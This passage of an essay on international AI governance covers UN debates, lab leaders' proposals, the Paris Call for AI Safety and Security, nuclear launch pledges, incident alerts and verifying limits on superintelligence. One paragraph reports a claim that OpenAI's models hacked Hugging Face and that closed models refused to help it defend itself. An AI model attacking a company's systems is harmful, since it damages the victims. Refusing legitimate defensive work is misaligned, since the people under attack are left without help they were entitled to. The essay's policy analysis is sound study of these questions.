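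In September the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the UN Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg notes that Xi's words at the White House the next day closely matched this. But "human control" is popular partly because it leaves open which humans are in control, so a Communist Party official and a digital rights campaigner could both support it.

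Amodei and Altman, who head two American labs, spoke at the same meeting. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and finally build a global alert system. Altman asked for rapid sharing of incident reports. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which contradicts the common claim that labs cannot slow down while others race. Both therefore wanted more international rules than the American government did.

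Other speakers at the council thought that safety rules could harm them. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that such measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, closed American models refused to help it defend itself, so his team used an open Chinese model. Different purposes do matter here, because a country that mainly wants cheap AI may see a licence or an expensive safety test as a barrier, while a lab that fears losing control of AI sees it as protection.

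On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The White House has rejected such oversight. China supports the UN, but has so far had to give up little to do so. If the overseers asked to inspect Alibaba's data centres or a military laboratory, Beijing might object as strongly as Washington.

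France has sought agreement among a smaller group. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

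Differences in vision do not easily explain who signed. OpenAI and Google both want to build AGI, but only one signed. The American and Chinese governments describe different futures, and neither signed. Their power more likely explains why they stayed out, since they have the most freedom to lose and can deal with each other directly. Verification hardly came up because the signatories promised too little to check.

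### What can rivals agree on anyway?

Agreement is easiest when each side would gain by keeping its promise even if the other cheated. Human control of nuclear weapons is the clearest case. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The pledge needs little verification because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval, whatever the rival does.

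The pledge does not remove all the risk, however. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to help it launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launches may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If AI made China's smaller arsenal easier to find and destroy, its generals might want missiles that could fire without waiting for orders. The pledge also does not prevent a human from deciding to launch because of a false warning from AI.

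Alerts are useful to rivals when an accident could look like an attack, because the country responsible wants the other to believe it was an accident. An agreement on alerts would be a good place to start, perhaps with a short list of incidents to report, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's critical systems without orders. But alerts work only if the other country answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

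The two governments could also work to keep biological weapons from terrorists, since each benefits from screening orders for synthetic DNA at home even if the other is careless. Governments' promises not to use AI for their own weapons would be harder to trust. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

Limits on superintelligence are much harder, because a country that kept its promise while its rival cheated could lose badly. Verification would help by reducing that loss. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country that holds back alone gets 1. If inspectors caught the rival cheating early enough for that country to catch up, the outcome might be worth 1.5. Restraint would then be the better choice if the chance of the rival holding back were above one third, instead of one half. If a country would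 rather win alone, inspections would also have to make cheating worth less to it than mutual restraint.

The most advanced models still need enormous data centres, which inspectors could look for. Satellites can find these buildings but cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors who went inside might learn commercial or military secrets, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want research into methods that confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and by then there may be no large buildings to inspect.
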